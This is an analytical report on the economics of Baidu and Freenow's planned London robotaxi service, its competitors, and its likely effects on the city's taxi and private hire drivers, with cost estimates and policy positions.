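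Remote staffing is the most uncertain cost. The trip would cost about £7.50 at Waymo's ratio of one worker to 43 cars, and £13.70 at one worker to three cars, which is within Baidu's old range. Even a free RT6 would save only £1.25 a trip, so the price of the car matters much less than its prominence in Baidu's publicity suggests.

Depot costs per car depend heavily on fleet size. According to Platform Aeronaut's summary of Lyft's third-quarter earnings call, Lyft planned to spend $10 million to $15 million on operating infrastructure in connection with Waymo. Spread over ten years, the middle of that range would come to about £50 per car per day for a fleet of 50 cars, or £5 for a fleet of 500, before rent and wages. Freenow would be wise to rent a modest site at first, though even that would need about 375 kilowatts of charging power for eight hours a night.

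### What would be left to share

A five-mile ride might sell for £15. Value added tax takes a sixth of that, because the zero rate for passenger transport covers only vehicles with at least ten seats. The remaining £12.50 is £3.50 more than the cost in the example, and the service would cover its running costs at about 14 trips per car per day. With 50 cars making 20 trips each per day, the surplus would be about £1.3 million a year, which would have to cover everything the example leaves out. A fleet of this size can show that the business might work, but its surplus is too small to fund software development.

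Lyft and Baidu have not published how they will divide the revenue. If Lyft paid Baidu a flat £50 per car per day for the software, the fee would come to £2.50 a trip at 20 trips a day and £5 at ten, and Lyft would bear the loss when cars stood idle. If Baidu instead took 20% of an after-tax fare of £12.50, it would receive £2.50 a trip however few trips there were. Lyft therefore has reason to prefer a share of fares until it knows how busy the cars will be.

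The service would not be profitable with a safety driver. At an assumed £20 an hour including employment costs, 16 hours of driving adds £320 a day, or £16 a trip, which raises the total cost to £25 a trip. Freenow would lose about £12.50 on every ride, or about £1.4 million a year with 15 cars, the number in Uber's trial. A company of Lyft's size can easily afford that for the experience, but supervised rides would be a testing expense.

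### Break-even in Wuhan

Baidu said in May 2024 that it expected Apollo Go to break even in Wuhan by the end of that year and make a profit there in 2025. In late 2025 it said the service had broken even in the city on unit economics, meaning that the average car earned enough to cover its running costs. This measure excludes research and head office costs. Baidu has not published the underlying figures, so it is unclear how it accounted for depots, remote staff or the falling value of the cars.

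If the statement is right, it is encouraging for London, because fares in Wuhan are very low. Chinese media reported in 2024 that a ten-kilometre Apollo Go ride cost between 4 and 16 yuan (about 45p to £1.75) with discounts. The £12.50 left from a London fare is at least seven times as much, for a slightly shorter trip.

Running robotaxis also costs far more in London than in Wuhan. Cleaners, mechanics and remote staff earn several times as much, and land for a depot is expensive. In Wuhan, Apollo Go could spread these costs over hundreds of cars and had years to reduce them. The London cars will start in a small area with slow traffic, using software that still needs a lot of training on the city's streets. Higher fares could make up for these disadvantages if each car completes 20 trips a day, but probably not if it completes only ten.

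The business is also vulnerable to a single fleet-wide fault, which could wipe out a year's surplus even if nobody was hurt. In Wuhan, the service stopped for about four months after the mass stoppage in March 2026. If the London fleet in the example lost four months of a year while Freenow kept paying its fixed costs, the average cost per trip that year would rise from £9 to £12.75, slightly more than the fare after tax.

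### What Freenow's survey can support

Freenow cites its Censuswide survey of 3,001 people as evidence of demand. In the survey, 58% said they would be likely to try an automated vehicle. If the sample was representative, the margin of error on that figure is about two percentage points. It is unclear from the release whether all the respondents were Londoners. If only some were, the margin would be wider but still small.

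Respondents' apparent confusion over what counts as an automated vehicle is a bigger problem. Only 48% said they had never ridden in one. If the other 52% had, and the sample represented London's roughly seven million adults, about 3.6 million Londoners would have taken such a ride.

Holiday trips cannot account for 3.6 million Londoners having ridden in a robotaxi. Waymo and Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi services in America and China, had each completed about 20 million rides by early 2026, and most of their customers were locals who used them repeatedly. Even at one ride each, 3.6 million Londoners would have taken about one in eleven of those rides. Some respondents may have answered "don't know", but Lyft did not publish the wording of the questions, which might have explained the discrepancy.

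The release's other results are hard to use for the same reason. Of the respondents, 51% gave excitement about the technology as a reason for choosing an automated vehicle and 43% gave reliability, although London had no such service for them to judge. Only 25% said they were excited about having another transport option. Nearly two-thirds of Londoners under 35 favoured having the vehicles available, but some of them may not plan to use one. The release also leaves out price and waiting time, and people usually choose which car to book by these.

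The YouGov poll for the London Assembly found 29% of Londoners likely to use a robotaxi. That share of Brent's adults is about 77,000 people, who could fill 50 cars by taking roughly five rides a year each. Demand on that scale is plausible, though the trips would have to be within the borough and spread across the day. A pilot therefore doesn't depend on the poll being accurate, but the poll is far too weak to support a decision to buy thousands of cars.

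### The other companies in London

Freenow has three sets of rivals that are running tests or carrying passengers in London. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer that works with Uber in other markets, has tested in Luxembourg but has no publicly known programme in London.

| Companies | Vehicle | Stage in early December 2026 | London fleet | Target for driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu and Freenow | Apollo RT6 | Tests with safety drivers | Possibly tens over the next year or two | 2027 |
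| Waymo | Jaguar I-PACE | Tests without passengers | No confirmed figure | September 2026, missed |
| Wayve and Uber | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Paid rides with safety drivers | Up to 15 in the passenger service | No date |
| Baidu and Uber | Apollo RT6 | Tests with safety drivers | No confirmed figure | No date |
| Pony.ai | None in London | No known tests | None known | None |

In June, AFP's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) described Wayve and Uber as racing to beat Waymo. Wayve and Uber were the first to carry paying passengers in London, but neither they nor Waymo has yet run a car there with an empty driver's seat. In September, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, declined to estimate when regulators would allow a wider deployment, according to The Irish Times.

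Waymo announced its London plans in October 2025 and began testing in the city before the end of that year, more than six months before Baidu. It has published much stronger safety evidence than any of the others and has long experience of running cars with nobody in them. Jaguar sold the model Waymo uses in Britain for years, which should make ordinary vehicle approval easier than for the RT6. The fleet company Moove is to look after the cars.

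Waymo plans to take bookings through its own app and has no human drivers in London to take trips when its robotaxis are unavailable. If it starts with a few dozen cars, it will have to restrict its area or accept long waits, whereas Freenow and Uber can send a human driver instead. In some American cities Waymo avoids this problem by offering its cars through Uber, and in Nashville it works with Lyft, but it has announced no such arrangement for London.

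Wayve and Uber are best placed to start gradually because they already have customers, licensed cars and software trained on London's streets since 2018. They lack a record of commercial driverless service, which both Waymo and Baidu have abroad.

### One supplier for Lyft and Uber

Baidu mentioned London tests with both Uber and Lyft in its third-quarter results. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on those results, adds that the test area is gradually growing, but does not specify which partner's cars are moving into new districts.

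Freenow therefore can't count on the RT6 to set it apart. If both services launch, a passenger could open either the Freenow or Uber app and get the same model with the same driving software. Freenow would have to compete with Uber, a much larger company, on price, waiting time and customer service. Lyft had just over 30 million active riders in the second quarter of 2026, while Uber reported about 200 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2025.

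Baidu gains more from the arrangement than either partner. It reaches the customers of two apps without building its own, and it can use recordings from both fleets to improve the driving system they share, if its contracts and data protection law allow this. Lyft also gets some benefit, because if Uber's cars encounter a difficult junction first, the next software update may help Freenow's cars handle it too. Some of the evidence for national approval could also serve both services, although each would need its own passenger permit and special orders for its own cars.

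By the same geometry as before, however, if 20 idle RT6s in one area are split evenly between Freenow and Uber, the average pickup distance on each app is about 41% longer than if one app could send all 20. The companies could avoid this by starting in different parts of London, but neither has announced a passenger service area.

Baidu will also decide, within the limits of its contracts, which partners get cars when there are not enough. The companies have not disclosed whether Lyft has a guaranteed number of cars or any exclusive territory. Uber can bargain harder than Lyft because it can turn to Wayve if Baidu's terms are poor or its deliveries are late.

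A serious failure would also affect Freenow more than Uber. If regulators suspended the RT6's driving system, the Baidu services of both companies would stop, even if only one partner's car had caused the problem. Uber would still have Wayve's cars, but Freenow would have no robotaxis in London until Lyft found another developer and got a new vehicle tested and approved.

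## Effects on London's taxi and private hire drivers

Freenow's taxi and private hire drivers could lose bookings to the RT6 if it succeeds, though Freenow would fall back on them if regulators suspended the car. Ride-hailing apps have transformed the drivers' trade over the past fifteen years, which makes the effect of robotaxis harder to isolate.

### How many drivers London has

Transport for London (TfL) counts licences every week. The latest reported figures are from different dates.

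| | Black cabs | Private hire |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 15,938 (3 May 2026) | 111,263 (26 July 2026) |
| Licensed vehicles | 14,028 (19 October 2025) | 93,884 (26 July 2026) |

The number of black-cab drivers comes from TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026), the number of cabs from DM News' *London taxi driver numbers continue to fall* (2025), and both private hire figures from TaxiPoint's *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (2026). London has about 127,000 licensed black-cab and private hire drivers in total, but some work part-time or not at all.

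The number of black-cab drivers peaked at 25,538 in 2013/14, according to TfL's *Licensing information* (2025). The number of private hire drivers doubled from about 59,000 in 2009/10 to nearly 118,000 in 2016/17, as Uber spread. In a letter to TfL, the London Assembly blamed the steep decline in taxi drivers on TfL and the government's slow response to ride-hailing apps.

The London Assembly's January briefing repeats a prediction that London will have no black cabs by 2045 if their number keeps falling at the current rate. A straight line through TfL's figures from 2013/14 to 2024/25 gives almost the same date. But much of that fall came in a single pandemic year, when the number of cabs dropped from 18,504 to 13,461, and the fleet has since grown slightly. The number of drivers is more worrying, because it fell by another 4% in the year to May 2026. Attributing later losses of black-cab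 drivers to robotaxis will require evidence that the decline became faster.

### Training, costs and earnings

Drivers must pass the Knowledge to drive a black cab anywhere in London. The test requires them to memorise more than 100 square miles of streets, which usually takes years. A new electric cab can cost more than £70,000, according to DM News' *The Knowledge vs. The Economy* (2026). In 2025 the London Assembly asked the government to restore a £7,500 grant for each plug-in taxi and to exempt taxis from value added tax. In return for the study and expense, black-cab drivers can pick up passengers in the street and at ranks as well as through apps.

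Private hire is the easier route into the trade, because drivers can use a satnav and an ordinary car, which many of them rent. But they still pay hundreds of pounds before they earn anything, TaxiPoint reported. They must also pass a test on safety, equality and regulation. According to DM News, only 54% of private hire applicants pass, compared with 94% of taxi drivers.

Earnings are much harder to compare, because most drivers are paid by the trip and cover their own costs. The IWGB, a union that represents private hire drivers, says in its petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that these drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. The union gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for drivers who spend much of their day waiting for bookings.

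Fixed costs also make drivers vulnerable to a small loss of work. Suppose a private hire driver takes £900 a week in fares and pays £300 for the car and insurance and £100 for charging, leaving £500. If bookings fall by 10%, fares fall to £810 and charging to £90, but the £300 stays the same. The driver is left with £420, 16% less than before. A black-cab driver still paying for a new cab could lose a larger share of their income.

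The losses would also fall unevenly across London's communities. *Driverless cars could run us off the road* (Jeraj, 2025) reports that 42% of the drivers are Asian or Asian British.

### How robotaxis could change the work

Robotaxis could affect drivers in several ways at once, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Fewer bookings | Drivers get fewer bookings per hour online where robotaxis operate, but not in similar areas without them |
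| Lower fares | Prices fall for the same route at the same hour |
| A larger market | Total trips grow faster than elsewhere, and human drivers' trips do not fall |
| Harder trips | Human drivers do more late, long or assisted trips, and drive further without a passenger |
| New jobs | Company payrolls list depot and remote staff in London, including former drivers |

Freenow and Uber have most of the data for the first four. Permit holders must publish reports, which will probably include the number of robotaxi journeys but won't show how many bookings human drivers lost.

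A small fleet is unlikely to lower fares. The Irish Times reported that Uber charges about the same for Wayve's supervised cars as for ordinary ones. A company with 50 robotaxis can keep them busy at the normal price, so it gains little from a discount. In a fleet of thousands, many cars would stand idle at quiet times. An extra trip adds only about £1.50 in costs in the earlier example, so the operator could cut prices sharply at midday and still make money on those trips. A human driver couldn't match that price for long because it wouldn't cover the driver's time.

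Human drivers would probably keep more of the work at busy times. In the earlier example of a hybrid network, 20 robotaxis could take all the midday trips but only a fifth of those on a Friday evening. Drivers would therefore lose steady daytime work but keep most of the evening rush, as well as trips outside the robotaxis' area and trips for passengers who need help. Some of this work, such as long airport runs, pays well, but drivers who work only during the day would lose more than those who work nights.

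Supervised rides would create some driving work. If Freenow ran 50 RT6s for 16 hours a day, it would need about 140 safety drivers, each working 40 hours a week. Existing drivers would have an advantage because they already hold the licence these safety drivers would need. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* discusses whether this is a new skilled occupation or a temporary job, and it would be temporary if Freenow's plans work.

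### 50, 500 and 5,000 robotaxis

Before the pandemic, TfL estimated that people made roughly 400,000 taxi and private hire trips a day in London. London still has about as many private hire drivers, so this is a reasonable working estimate. It may be too low, though, because it comes to barely three trips a day per licensed driver. If the surveys behind it missed half of the trips, the percentages in the table would halve.

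The table assumes that each robotaxi makes 20 trips a day and that a full-time driver makes 12 trips a day, five days a week.

| Robotaxis | Trips a day | Share of 400,000 | Equivalent full-time drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.25% | about 120 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.5% | about 1,170 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 25% | about 11,700 |

Fifty robotaxis would have little effect across London, but a larger one if they all worked in one borough. If Brent's share of London's taxi and private hire trips matches its share of the adult population, it has about 15,000 a day. Fifty RT6s would carry one in fifteen of those, which a driver who works mostly around Wembley might notice.

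At present, drivers face more competition from other human drivers than from robotaxis. TaxiPoint's *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026) gives 105,032 private hire drivers at the end of the 2025/26 reporting year. By 26 July there were about 6,200 more. If demand stayed the same and the new licence holders worked as much as the others, the average driver lost between 5 and 6% of their bookings in about four months. That is more than twice the loss that 500 robotaxis would cause. Drivers have already reported longer waits between jobs.

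GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* quotes Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, who did not expect major effects on private hire jobs within a year. The first fleets will be small, which supports his view.

With a fleet of 5,000, however, new jobs would replace only some of the lost work. With one remote worker on duty for every ten cars, 16 hours a day, the fleet would need about 1,400 full-time remote staff. At Waymo's ratio of one to 43, it would need about 330. Cleaning each car for 45 minutes a day would take another 650 people. Even with the higher remote staffing, and even if mechanics and other depot workers doubled the total, about 4,100 jobs would replace those of 11,700 drivers, and the remote jobs might be outside Britain.

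The table also counts every robotaxi trip as one taken from a human driver. If a fifth of the trips were new, 5,000 robotaxis would take 80,000 trips a day from drivers instead of 100,000.

### San Francisco, Wuhan and New York

Robotaxis can quickly gain a large share of the ride-hailing market, as they have in San Francisco. Unofficial estimates from 2025 put Waymo's share of the city's ride-hailing trips at about one in four, more than Lyft's, according to the London Assembly's *Call for evidence* (2026).

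That share alone does not show how many trips human drivers lost. If they made 100 trips before Waymo arrived and still make 100, the total must have grown to 133 for Waymo to have a quarter. The market could grow by a third over several years, particularly in a city recovering from the pandemic, but robotaxis probably did not cause all of that growth. More likely, Waymo took some trips from drivers and created others. A proper study would compare how the number of human-driven trips and drivers' hourly earnings changed after Waymo arrived with how they changed in a similar city without robotaxis.

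The evidence on prices is better. Obi, an app that compares ride fares, collected nearly 90,000 price offers in San Francisco in March and April 2025. The average was about $20 for Waymo, $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft, so Waymo had become a major competitor while charging more. Obi recorded the prices offered to passengers, not drivers' earnings, but its results suggest that losing bookings is a more immediate risk to drivers than a price war.

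Chinese media reported in the summer of 2024 that a ten-kilometre ride in Wuhan cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver and 4 to 16 yuan in a discounted Apollo Go car. Taxi drivers complained that the robotaxis were taking their customers, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to restrict them. The complaints show that drivers felt threatened, but not how much income they lost to robotaxis, because they were also competing with a growing number of ordinary ride-hailing cars.

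Apollo Go's four-month absence from Wuhan after the mass stoppage created an unusual chance to measure how robotaxis affect human drivers, because the absence wasn't caused by a change in demand. Researchers could compare human drivers' bookings and earnings before, during and after the gap with those in another Chinese city where nothing changed. If Apollo Go had been taking much of their work, earnings in the districts it served should have risen sharply in April. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, though the ride-hailing platforms must have the data.

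In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul scaled back plans to allow robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected, The Irish Times reported.

### What drivers' groups and politicians want

A spokesperson for the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black-cab drivers, said in 2025 that there was "no chance" of driverless cabs encroaching on the trade, because passengers enjoy talking to drivers and feel safer with them. Phil Farrelly, the driver who told The New York Times about the jam near Tower Bridge, expects robotaxis to be a novelty in London. Street hails and wheelchair ramps give black cabs some protection. But a customer who books a cab through Freenow could just as easily accept an RT6, and Waymo's growth in San Francisco suggests that many passengers are willing to ride without a driver to talk to.

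Private hire drivers are much more worried, and their unions disagree about how far to resist:

- GMB wants a "just transition", including retraining and new jobs for drivers. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, it asked the Department for Transport and TfL to start planning before any deployment.
- The App Drivers & Couriers Union wants a legally enforceable version of such a plan. In July it asked the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, to pause the rollout, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*.
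- IWGB wants the Mayor and TfL to stop driverless cars altogether.

IWGB warns that robotaxis will destroy "100,000s of jobs". It counts 300,000 private hire drivers in the UK, so losses on that scale would require robotaxis to replace a large share of them nationwide. London would need 20,000 robotaxis, each making 20 trips a day, to carry all of its 400,000 daily trips. Lyft has mentioned no more than hundreds of robotaxis for the city.

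TaxiPoint reported that GMB also wants operators held accountable for the disruption, but how much they could pay is unclear. A levy of £1 on every robotaxi trip would raise about £365,000 a year from 50 cars and £36.5 million from 5,000. The larger sum is about £3,100 a year for each full-time driver's worth of lost trips, which might cover a training course but would not replace a lost income.

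The London Assembly's Transport Committee heard from private hire drivers who were "desperately worried" about their livelihoods. It asked TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for the sector. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, said London must be willing to refuse robotaxis if they can't meet the needs of all Londoners.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, has taken a middle position. In late 2025 he said that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods", TaxiPoint reported. In June 2026 he warned that the work of London's 120,000 private hire drivers could be automated, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*, though TfL's count of drivers is lower. He said he was neither an alarmist nor an evangelist, and that his independent AI and jobs taskforce was considering the issue. He has since raised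 the possibility of capping robotaxis, partly to protect drivers' livelihoods. His promise on jobs goes further than any plan he has announced, though TfL's power to refuse consent gives him some leverage.

Ministers talk mainly about new jobs. Simon Lightwood called self-driving taxis "a transformative opportunity", according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* (2026). Heidi Alexander has said the technology will create 38,000 jobs by the mid-2030s. Wolmar objects that she did not explain how, and that thousands of drivers would surely lose their jobs. The forecast covers the whole industry across the country, so it could be right even if London's drivers lost heavily, because the new jobs may be in other places or require different skills. Burnham had not taken a public position by early September.

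### Freenow's promise to support drivers

Thomas Zimmermann, Freenow's chief executive, said in July that the company's priority was ensuring that the technology "supports the professional drivers who keep London moving". Freenow has reason to mean this because it needs human drivers for most trips and all of the busiest hours, and it has lobbied on their behalf. In GB News' *London's iconic black cab industry could be 'on brink of collapse'*, Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's UK manager, complained that financial support for the trade from TfL and central government had almost disappeared while the costs of the Knowledge and licensing were rising.

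Freenow's stated plans offer drivers much less. Lyft's July release promises faster pickups, which depend on having more cars waiting nearby, and drivers generally earn nothing while they wait. Unless demand grows at least as fast as the fleet, passengers benefit at drivers' expense. The release does not mention guaranteed earnings, retraining, or jobs for drivers in the robotaxi operation.

Drivers would gain if the RT6 brought enough new customers to the app. Suppose 50 RT6s make 1,000 trips a day, 300 of which people would not otherwise have taken by taxi or private hire. Human drivers would lose the other 700. To make up for this, people drawn to the app by the RT6 would have to take 700 extra rides a day with human drivers, or seven for every ten robotaxi trips. Lyft expects this kind of extra business but has not published a comparable figure.

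The promise is most believable for the next year or two, when the RT6 fleet will be too small to harm drivers much and supervised rides could employ some of them. It is hard to reconcile with a large driverless fleet, because such a fleet saves money by not paying drivers. Freenow could let others test the promise by publishing its drivers' average bookings and earnings per hour logged in to the app, for Brent and for a similar borough without RT6s, starting before the first public ride.
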